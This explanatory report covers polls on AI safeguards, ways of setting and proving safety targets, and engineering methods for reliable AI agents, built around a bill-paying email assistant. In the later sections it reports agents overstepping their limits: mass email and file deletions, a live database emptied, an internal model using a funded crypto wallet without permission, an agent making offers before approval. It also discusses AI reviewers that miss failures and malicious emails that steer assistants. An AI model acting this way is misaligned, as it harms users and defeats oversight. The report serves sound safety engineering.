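People readily support a safeguard when the question mentions no drawback. Gallup and Quinnipiac both tried to correct for this by adding that development might slow down, and support stayed at 80% and 86%. These results don't necessarily show that people would accept a drawback in exchange for the safeguard, because Labow reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Those people wouldn't see a slowdown as a drawback, and it may even be part of why they support the safeguard.

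A better test is to explain the case against regulation before asking people whether they support it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, first briefing them on AI's benefits and the concern about harm and misuse. Respondents found some merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both Democrats and Republicans still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation.

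Asking about several priorities at once also helps show whether people endorse everything they see. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll did not, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 80% called human control "extremely" or "very" important, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, respondents could rate as many goals highly as they liked.

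None of these questions measures what people would accept in exchange for safety. With the email assistant, they might have to pay a higher monthly fee, wait before each payment, or approve every bill. Its maker could test this by letting customers choose between a version that pays bills at once and one that costs €2 more a month and waits a day so that the owner can cancel. If 84% want to be able to override the assistant but only 30% accept the delay, the company would know that it needs a quicker form of override.

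### Whom people trust to provide protection

Few Americans trust the industry to protect them by itself. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Australians take a similar view. In the Safe AI Campaign's poll, 62% thought AI companies were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost than putting proper safeguards in place, and 28% thought the opposite.

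Many people apparently want the government to have authority over AI that they doubt it will use well. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would give the government the final say and 16% the company. Yet CBS News (2026) found in a May poll that 67% of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

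People most favour experts outside both government and industry to oversee AI. In the Gallup survey, where respondents could choose more than one option, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% the government and 37% each company. The preference for independent experts was weaker for writing the rules, where 54% chose the government and 53% companies working together. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, also found that independent experts were the most trusted regulators. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine its development, the top three choices were international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of technology companies.

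Answers to questions about trust are as sensitive to wording as answers to questions about safeguards. In advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 58% for governments. But these figures include people with only "moderate" confidence, and the question was about companies, whereas Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. Answers also change when people can say they don't know enough. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the company Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model. Of those asked, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

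### How little people know about existing rules

In the Melbourne survey, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 49% in China to 5% in the Czech Republic, even though the EU had already adopted its AI Act, which applies there. The survey ended in January 2025, and the news of 2026 may have raised awareness since. But in Australia last January, only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, and 4% recalled any recent government announcement about AI.

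Only 43% of the Melbourne respondents thought that current rules and safeguards were adequate, but many of the others must have been judging rules they could not name. Their answers are good evidence that they feel unprotected, but poor evidence of gaps in the law. People who demand mandatory tests, for example, may be asking for a rule that is already partly in force. Complying with such a rule gains a company little trust unless its customers hear about it.

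### Differences between countries and between uses

Majorities in 46 of the 47 countries told Gillespie and colleagues that AI needs regulation, from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland. India was the exception at 48%. Views of existing safeguards differed more. In India, 73% of people found them adequate, compared with 23% in New Zealand, Finland and Japan.

Dissatisfied countries don't always want extra assurances the most. In Japan, which is one of them, only 69% of respondents said that measures such as monitoring and human override would make them more willing to trust AI, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The highest, 89%, came from Türkiye and Nigeria, though 70% of Nigerian respondents already found the safeguards adequate. People in some countries may agree with survey statements more readily, but that can't explain why so few Indians called for regulation.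 Most of the detailed polls on safeguards are American, and a company should not assume that their results hold in Japan or Nigeria.

Evidence on different uses of AI is thinner. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review that concentrates on North America and Europe, found that support varies widely with the field and the task. For example, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. People seem to accept AI as a tool much more readily than they let it make decisions about them. The email assistant falls somewhere between the two, because its owner has chosen it but it also decides what happens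 to the owner's money.

The Melbourne figure of 84% for human override is an average across the survey's four topics, which did not include cars. Human override can also mean different things for different products. A driver may need to take over within a second or two, a doctor can reconsider a diagnosis before treating anyone, and a chatbot's user can ignore the answer. Most of the American questions concern only the most powerful AI systems, so they are a weak guide to what people expect of a car or a bill-paying assistant, and pollsters would have to ask about each product by name to find out.

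### From poll answers to requirements

Six demands recur in these surveys, though the strength of the evidence for them varies widely. The most straightforward is proof of safety before release, which 76% of Americans supported in the Demand Progress poll. Respondents did not have to say what would count as proof. No one could prove that an AI assistant will never make a wrong payment, though its maker could show that it paid 10,000 test bills correctly.

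People also seem to want fewer malfunctions. In the Melbourne survey, 84% said they would be more willing to trust a system if somebody monitored its reliability. The figure doesn't show how many malfunctions they would accept, because a customer who expects one wrong payment in a lifetime and a customer who would tolerate one a year both count as agreeing.

Pollsters have rarely asked people directly about protection from hackers, which is surprising given how many people fear them. The AI Policy Institute found 70% support for requiring strong cybersecurity at companies that develop powerful models, but the stated purpose was to keep foreign governments from obtaining American technology. That result covers the theft of model weights, but a company would need a separate question about protection from malicious instructions in an email that make an AI assistant act against its owner.

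Human override has much broader support, with 84% in the Melbourne survey and 86% for an off switch. But an owner overriding the assistant by cancelling one payment is different from a developer shutting down the model, which stops it for every customer. Outside checks are also popular, particularly when the question specifies who does the checking and when.

Finally, people want companies to report failures and put them right. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested political messages about AI, found support for mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" both among people who worried about a future catastrophe and among those who didn't. In the Melbourne survey, 82% wanted to know who is accountable if something goes wrong. Accountability could mean a public apology, a fine or a refund, and someone whose assistant has paid the wrong person will probably care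 most about the refund.

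## Setting a safety target and proving it is met

Three quarters of Americans want companies to prove that AI systems are safe before release, but nobody can check such a proof without a precise definition of "safe". A usable target specifies a type of failure, a unit of use and a rate, such as at most one payment to the wrong person per 10,000 payments. CFG, a European think tank, argues that advanced AI needs strict "risk thresholds" like those for other high-risk technologies. Pollsters rarely ask the public for a number, but an Australian survey came close by asking people to compare AI with flying.

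### As safe as flying

Ready Research and the University of Queensland designed the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) to help governments and companies make decisions about AI safety. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of the 933 Australians questioned in the 2025 edition expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and total deaths at about 150 a year. These figures imply 4.5 billion flights a year, so "flight" must mean one passenger's trip, not one plane's.

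The 94% is strong evidence that people want AI to be very safe, but weaker evidence that they want a failure rate of 1 in 30 million. Few respondents can have known that number. "Safety standards" could also mean the inspections, pilot licences and accident investigations that people associate with airlines. Respondents could also ask for airline-grade safety without giving anything up, as they could with most of the safeguards in other polls.

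SARA also included questions about what people would give up for safety. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These questions are better than most because they present safety as a trade-off, but the trade-offs are hypothetical, and a respondent who has little use for AI gives up little by waiting. The answers also predate the AI break-ins of mid-2026, since the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025.

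### Where "4,000 times" comes from

According to Noetel, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying based on expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' own assessments. The article does not show the calculation, but it compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. A Dreamliner carries roughly 300 people, so five crashes a day would kill about 550,000 people a year. That is about 3,650 times the 150 airline deaths a year, which is close to the 4,000 figure.

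AI systems do not kill 550,000 people a year. The figure is presumably an average over possible futures, most of which contain no catastrophe at all:

expected deaths per year = chance of a catastrophe × deaths if it happens ÷ number of years

Noetel cites forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. A ratio of 4,000 means 600,000 expected deaths a year, or 45 million over the roughly 75 years until then. A 2% chance produces that total if the catastrophe kills about 2.2 billion people. The same calculation with a ratio of 30,000 and a 12% chance gives about 2.8 billion. Both ratios therefore fit a catastrophe that kills between a quarter and a third of humanity, a plausible average if some of the imagined catastrophes kill everyone.

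The forecasts are old and probably come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 89 experts made forecasts and discussed them in four stages. Forecasters who had seen today's AI agents might give higher numbers, or lower ones if they were impressed by how well the world has coped so far.

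More recent estimates don't fit the formula. The Delphi study of 272 experts, which University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) also describes, covers only five years and can count purely financial damage as catastrophic, so its percentages can't be converted into deaths.

The comparison with flying therefore sets actual deaths against forecasts. Any error in the forecasts changes the ratio proportionally, so if the true chance of catastrophe is a tenth of what was forecast, AI is 400 times as risky as flying rather than 4,000. Even if the forecasts were a hundred times too high, AI would still be 40 times as risky. The comparison does support the claim that forecasters see much more danger in AI than the public says it would accept.

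The risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't show how often AI systems malfunction. An email assistant might pay every bill correctly for decades before an unrelated catastrophe, or pay half of them wrongly without a catastrophe ever happening. SARA also doesn't provide a single target. Most Australians would wait ten years to bring the risk down to 0.5%, but they have not necessarily agreed to live with that risk. By the same arithmetic, it is still about 1,000 times the risk of flying.

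### Safer than a human driver

Another way to set a target is to compare the machine with the person it replaces, which researchers have done mostly for self-driving cars. The obvious minimum is that the car should crash no more often than a human driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) summarises experiments from 2020 by Liu and colleagues, in which people found this far from enough and demanded substantially safer cars.

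In an earlier survey, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk, for human-driven or self-driving cars. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half of the respondents wanted the risk to be around a hundred times lower than existing traffic risk.

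One reason may be that most people rate their own driving as better than average, as Nees found in a 2019 study described in the same review. To someone who believes they drive three times as safely as the average person, a car that is only twice as safe would seem like a step down. A 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did, which makes sense because they never had control of the car.

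The maker of an email assistant could set a target in the same way. Suppose owners who pay their own bills make a mistake on one in 200. If they wanted the assistant to be five times as reliable, it could get at most one in 1,000 wrong. The owners' error rate and the fivefold improvement are invented, and the maker would have to measure both. The research on cars suggests asking owners how often they make mistakes, because many will underestimate it.

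### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant's maker tests it on 10,000 bills and it pays every one correctly. Its failure rate is evidently low but may not be zero, because an assistant that fails once in 20,000 payments would often pass this test.

A simple formula gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible. As before, *p* is the chance of failure on each payment, and the payments are independent. The chance of *n* payments without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5%:

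(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures. If the true rate were higher than this limit, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

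For the 10,000 bills, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 payments. An assistant that makes three payments a day could still make a mistake every three years. To support a stricter target, the maker needs a longer clean run:

| Target, at three payments a day | Highest acceptable failure rate | Payments without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong payment a year | 1 in 1,100 | 3,300 |
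| One in ten years | 1 in 11,000 | 33,000 |
| One in sixty years | 1 in 66,000 | 200,000 |
| The airline figure | 1 in 30 million | 90 million |

One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the maker would need about 142 million payments instead of 90 million to support the airline figure.

The airline figure is probably too strict for an ordinary wrong payment, since the bank may be able to recover the money. It makes more sense for a failure that ruins somebody. A maker could reasonably set one target for late payments and a much stricter one for a failure that empties the account.

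One assistant making three payments a day would need about 82,000 years to make 90 million payments. A million assistants would need a month, so a popular product can gather this evidence quickly, but the evidence comes from customers using their own money after the release. It is hardest to obtain before release, which is when some people demand it.

A large number of payments can also mislead when a bill's layout alone determines whether the assistant misreads it. If the test bills use only 300 layouts, 90 million payments amount to 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of misread layouts is 1%.

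Nobody can test the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 this way. Showing that it is below 2% would take 150 centuries like this one, all without a catastrophe, so Noetel had to rely on forecasts.

### What the robotaxi record shows

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

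Ten years later, a robotaxi company has driven almost that far. Waymo, which carries paying passengers in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
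|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages are based on crash counts of very different sizes. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had over 1,000. In the most serious category, they had about three, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance has more effect on a count that small. The 95% range for a count of three is about one to nine, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58. The record is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

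It is weaker evidence about deaths, because the table combines them with serious injuries. At the rate that RAND used, about three people would have died in ordinary traffic over the same distance. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have fallen just short of showing that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that it was ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

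The rule of three also helps interpret the figures for single cities. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. The upper limit is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. A fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without such a crash. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67 million miles without one, which puts the upper limit at 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

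The measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on the comparison group. Waymo takes its human crash rates from police reports on passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because police reports miss many minor crashes, the company also raises the human rate for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

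There are other reasons for caution. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. When the total had reached 170 million miles, Hawkins (2026) reported in The Verge that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. The analysis also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car's driving contributed to the crash. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but a robotaxi might confuse other drivers in ways that a human doesn't. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

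For injury crashes, Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the benchmark. That is more than the four to five times that Liu and colleagues found tolerable, but far short of the hundredfold improvement half of their respondents wanted. This comparison is rough because the survey was not about these particular crashes. Still, no other AI system has a public safety record that comes as close to showing whether it meets people's expectations.

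### Updates, new uses and attackers

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same during and after the test, but a software update can change it. If the maker of the email assistant replaces the model, 90 million clean payments with the old model set no limit on the failure rate of the new one. The old record is still useful evidence if the change is small and the maker can show which parts it affects, but engineers must then judge how much weight to give it, because they can't calculate that from the number of clean payments alone.

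Frequent updates can make strict targets impossible to demonstrate. A maker that tests 10,000 payments before each monthly update can never show from those tests that the version on sale has a failure rate below 1 in 3,300. A million customers would make 90 million payments in a month, but by then the next update would replace the version they had used. Design methods that lower the failure rate therefore matter a great deal.

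Waymo's total has a similar weakness. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, assessed the fleet after 56.7 million miles. Waymo has driven about four fifths of its present total since then, presumably with several versions of the software. A good average over all these miles doesn't guarantee that the latest version is as good, although a serious decline would eventually show up in the crash reports.

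A new use causes the same problem even if the software stays the same. Waymo's figures come from cities with mild winters, so they are weak evidence about driving in snow. Paying a million printed electricity bills does not show that an assistant can handle a plumber's handwritten invoices. A test puts a limit on the likely failure rate only for the mix of cases it contained. If 1% of a new customer's bills are handwritten and the assistant always misreads them, that customer will see one failure in 100 payments, regardless of the failure rate the maker measured before.

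Attackers undermine the evidence more severely, because they don't pick their emails at random. If one wording in a billion makes the assistant send money to a stranger, ninety million randomly chosen emails would probably not contain it, and the assistant would pass. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time, so the failure rate against this attacker is close to 100%. Paying experts to attack the system is a better test, but the result depends on their skill and on how long they try. If they fail, the test shows that the system resisted those people for that long, but it doesn't give a failure rate such as 1 in 30 million.

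### What the public thinks testing can do

People who call for safety tests do not necessarily believe that tests can guarantee safety. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether opinions change when a text describes AI in human terms, and found little immediate effect. They also asked 815 Americans with no background in computer science how far testing can eliminate an AI system's flaws, prevent hackers from breaking into it, and prevent it from harming people. Participants answered these questions before reading the text, choosing among five answers from "not at all" to "to a very large extent" or saying they were unsure.

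The average answer was between 2.07 and 2.33 in each of the five groups. If the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 4, as their other results suggest, this is slightly above "to a moderate extent". The published averages combine the three questions, so they don't show whether people trust testing less against hackers than against ordinary flaws. People should trust it less against hackers, because a test with no failures gives an upper limit for the rate of malfunction on familiar tasks but not for the rate of successful attacks. The participants, again recruited through Prolific, had a median age of 37, so older Americans may think differently.

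These beliefs can change quickly. One randomly chosen group read articles about the dangers of AI, and its average fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The other groups read neutral explanations of AI technology, and their averages rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The questions after the reading differed from those before it, so neither change means much alone. But every group answered the same questions, so the gap of about half a point between the first group and the others is most likely due to the texts.

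If a few articles can lower confidence in testing, a company's advertising can probably raise it. "Passed 10,000 safety tests" sounds like proof to anyone who doesn't know the rule of three. It would be more informative to say that the assistant made no mistakes in 10,000 test payments, so it probably gets no more than one in 3,300 similar bills wrong, as long as nobody is trying to fool it.

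## Preventing and limiting malfunction

A test measures how often an AI assistant fails but doesn't make it fail less. To reduce failures, engineers who build aircraft, cars and power stations follow a fairly fixed series of steps: they define the conditions in which people may use the system, list what could go wrong, test, add safeguards around the risky parts, release the product gradually and monitor it afterwards. The maker of an email assistant can follow the same steps, although some work less well when the central part is a trained model.

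### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why engineers don't rely on testing alone before trusting a critical system. In an airliner, catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. If nothing is known about a system except that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Supporting the airliner target by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still need more than a century. Requiring 95% confidence instead of even odds, as in the rule of three, would triple these figures.

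Aircraft makers need far less testing because they can examine each part of the design and explain why it behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work makes the makers 95% confident that the software contains no faults, a run of failure-free hours supports a prediction of ten times as many further hours without failure. Nobody can examine a trained model this thoroughly. The two researchers conclude that engineers should trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that people fully understand.

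This argument matters most for rare disasters. Testing can give useful evidence of whether a system meets a target of one failure in a thousand, if the test cases match real use. The assistant's maker can therefore measure how often it pays late, but needs other protection against an emptied account.

Simple safeguards are not always available, however. A self-driving car's emergency brake has to recognise a pedestrian, which requires AI. The assistant is easier to protect because a short program can compare an amount with a limit, though no short program can check whether the owner owes the plumber €300.

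### Conditions of use and a list of hazards

In car engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. The assistant's domain might be limited to bills in English that arrive as PDF files, are for no more than €500, and come from companies the owner has paid before. The assistant would pass everything else to the owner. An ordinary program can check each of these conditions. "Genuine bills only" would be useless as a condition, because checking it would require detecting every fake.

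The maker then works out what could go wrong within those conditions. In one established method, HAZOP, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding guidewords for AI, such as "is a lie". Applied to the assistant, with one more guideword for duplicates, the method might produce this list:

| Guideword | Malfunction | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
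|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant overlooks the electricity bill | Fees, eventually disconnection | Alert when an expected monthly bill is missing |
| Late | It pays after the due date | A late fee | Daily list of unpaid bills |
| Wrong | It pays €480 instead of €48 | Money tied up or lost | Comparison with earlier bills |
| Twice | It treats a reminder as a new bill | Money tied up | Refusal of invoice numbers already paid |
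| Untrue | It reports a payment it never made | The owner stops checking | Confirmation taken from the bank's records |

Engineers traditionally also calculate how likely each hazard is. For a power grid, they combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with every new version. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and writing down the assumptions. A maker might estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 bills is paid twice. That estimate is enough to show that the duplicate check is worth building, though it is too rough to prove the product safe.

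### Testing on ordinary, rare and altered bills

A random sample of real bills shows how the assistant performs on ordinary ones. Unusual cases seldom turn up in such a sample, so testers have to create them, such as a credit note, a bill for €0.00, or a mailbox with 50,000 messages.

An AI agent can work well repeatedly and still fail in a rare case. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer whose coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, completed ten file-recovery jobs smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent had to clean up a test copy containing 614 folders that were really links to the original files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. After ten successes, a failure rate of one in four is still reasonably possible, and even a thousand jobs would not have revealed this fault if none of them had included such links.

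Testers can also alter familiar cases in ways that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues changed date formats and renamed data fields, and most agents handled these changes. Rewording caused more trouble, and the latest models were only modestly better at handling it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61% of tasks in all three attempts when the screen stayed the same, but 56% when its appearance changed slightly each time.

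### How consistent agents are

An owner has only one chance to get a payment right, so an assistant's average success rate matters less than whether it succeeds every time. In the same study, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap. Of 24 tasks that came out right at least once in five attempts, only 12 came out right all five times.

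Newer models still have this problem. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated office, with other AI models playing their coworkers. The best of eleven models, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solved 68% of the 100 tasks on an average attempt. In three attempts, it solved 84% at least once and 50% every time.

Astra solved half the tasks on every attempt, 34% on only some attempts, and 16% on none. If every attempt had the same independent 68% chance of success, it would have solved only 32% of the tasks every time, and 97% rather than 84% at least once. Success therefore depends partly on the task.

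These tasks were harder than handling a typical gas bill. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who tried some of them alone met 40% of the requirements, though they were working at an unfamiliar company with a clock that ran eight times too fast. The kind of failure is more relevant to the email assistant than the rate. On average, agents met 93% of the technical requirements but only 70% of those that depended on other people, such as getting approval. In two of three attempts at one task, Astra offered an advertiser a broadcast slot before the sales manager had agreed. The email assistant might promise a plumber payment by Friday before its owner has accepted the bill.

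More capable models don't automatically malfunction less. When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, cases where they failed to do something required fell by 30%, but cases where they did something they shouldn't have fell by only 10%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

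### A hundred steps at 99%

Paying a bill takes several steps, such as opening the email, reading the amount and filling in the payment form. Suppose a month's bills take 100 steps and the assistant has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a month without any error is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For a 99% chance of a faultless month, the assistant would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

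Error correction makes a faultless month much more likely. Suppose the assistant checks every step, notices 90% of its errors, and repeats those steps until they are right. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of a faultless month rises to about 90%. If the check catches only half the errors, the chance is about 61%.

But the assistant has to notice the error in time. It can close the wrong email and open the right one, but it may not be able to recall a payment. Repeating a step also doesn't help if the cause remains, for example if the assistant misreads a company's layout every time. Checks raise false alarms too. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would do so about once a month.

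Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much correction and clearer instructions help in practice. They compared the share of tasks that three agents solved three times out of three:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation of the error | 56% | 67% | 50% |
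| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63% | 71% | 63% |

In the retry settings, the test's scoring showed when an attempt had failed. An owner rarely has such a reliable signal, so these results probably overstate how much retries would help at home. Clearer instructions don't need that signal, and for GPT-5 and Claude they helped about as much as unexplained retries. For example, "Pay each bill two days before it is due, and ask me about new companies" is clearer than "pay my bills". Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words was less dependable, since it made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so.

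### An emptied inbox and deleted files

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing without permission. This had worked on a practice inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version no longer contained the instruction to wait. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

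An instruction in a conversation is only text that the model reads, and the agent's software can lose it. The remedy is to give the agent permission to read and label emails but not to delete them, because that restriction still applies if the instruction is lost.

In July, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers reported that the model had deleted their files or databases. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, explained that in most cases users had given the coding agent Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox, a closed-off area that the agent's commands cannot leave. He said the model had tried to make the computer's shorthand for the user's home folder refer to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the real home folder (quoted in Willison, 2026).

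One developer, Bruno Lemos, lost live data for a different reason. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026) records that the address given for the test database led to the live one. When the agent cleaned up after its tests, it emptied a table of real users. A more careful model might have noticed the error, but a database account without permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss whichever model was used.

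OpenAI responded by changing its instructions to the model, steering users towards safer settings and adding safeguards, according to a statement quoted on Slashdot. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that Codex now checks what a deletion command will delete before running it. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, found no reports of deletions with the sandbox or the approval settings switched on. This suggests that those safeguards work, but calculating how much they reduce the risk would require knowing how many people used each setting.

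### Checks outside the model

The €500 limit is dependable because the model can't change it. The same payment tool could also block payments to companies not on the owner's list and payments for invoice numbers it has already paid. Commercial products have begun to include such checks. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a service in which agents buy things with payment tokens, without access to the card itself, and the owner confirms each purchase with Face ID.

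A limit on an assistant's payment tool fails if the assistant can reach the money another way, such as by logging in to the bank's website. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June an internal OpenAI model needed tokens to test a trading app. When it failed to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value. The safest protection against such behaviour is to keep the keys to other accounts where the agent can't reach them.

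OpenAI warns that asking users to approve every action also carries a risk, because constant interruptions lead them to switch to full access, the setting in which most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened. The company's alternative is a second AI system that reviews actions outside the sandbox. In one sample of 720 actions, the reviewer rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. That is far fewer than 720 interruptions, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the reviewer let through.

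### Why a second model may miss the same mistake

Engineers have long used redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over or outvote a faulty one. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, presents a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after landing. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, so if dirt covers one lens, two good images remain.

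Extra copies of a trained model don't help in the same way. If three models learned from the same photographs, and few of these showed a wet runway at dusk, all three may misjudge that scene even if the cameras are clean. Models from different companies can share weaknesses too, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. Two such models might both read 03/04 on an American invoice as April 3 instead of March 4.

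Barres and colleagues found that models also overlook the same failures. They asked five models to read records of the simulated office days and judge whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed attempts. Inattention explains only some of this, because in 39% of the errors these judges let pass, they had described the act and said it was right. The models evidently apply similar standards for what an agent may do, though the experiment doesn't show that similar training is the cause.

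A model with a list of specific requirements did much better, matching the agreed verdict of two human reviewers on 95% of 150 attempts. The assistant's maker should have the second model answer a narrow question, such as "Has the owner approved this company?", instead of whether the payment seems fine. A different kind of evidence, such as the check digits in international bank account numbers, is better still, because an ordinary program can use them to detect most misread numbers without AI. If the program and the model give different results, the assistant should ask its owner.

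### Unfamiliar bills, gradual release and rollback

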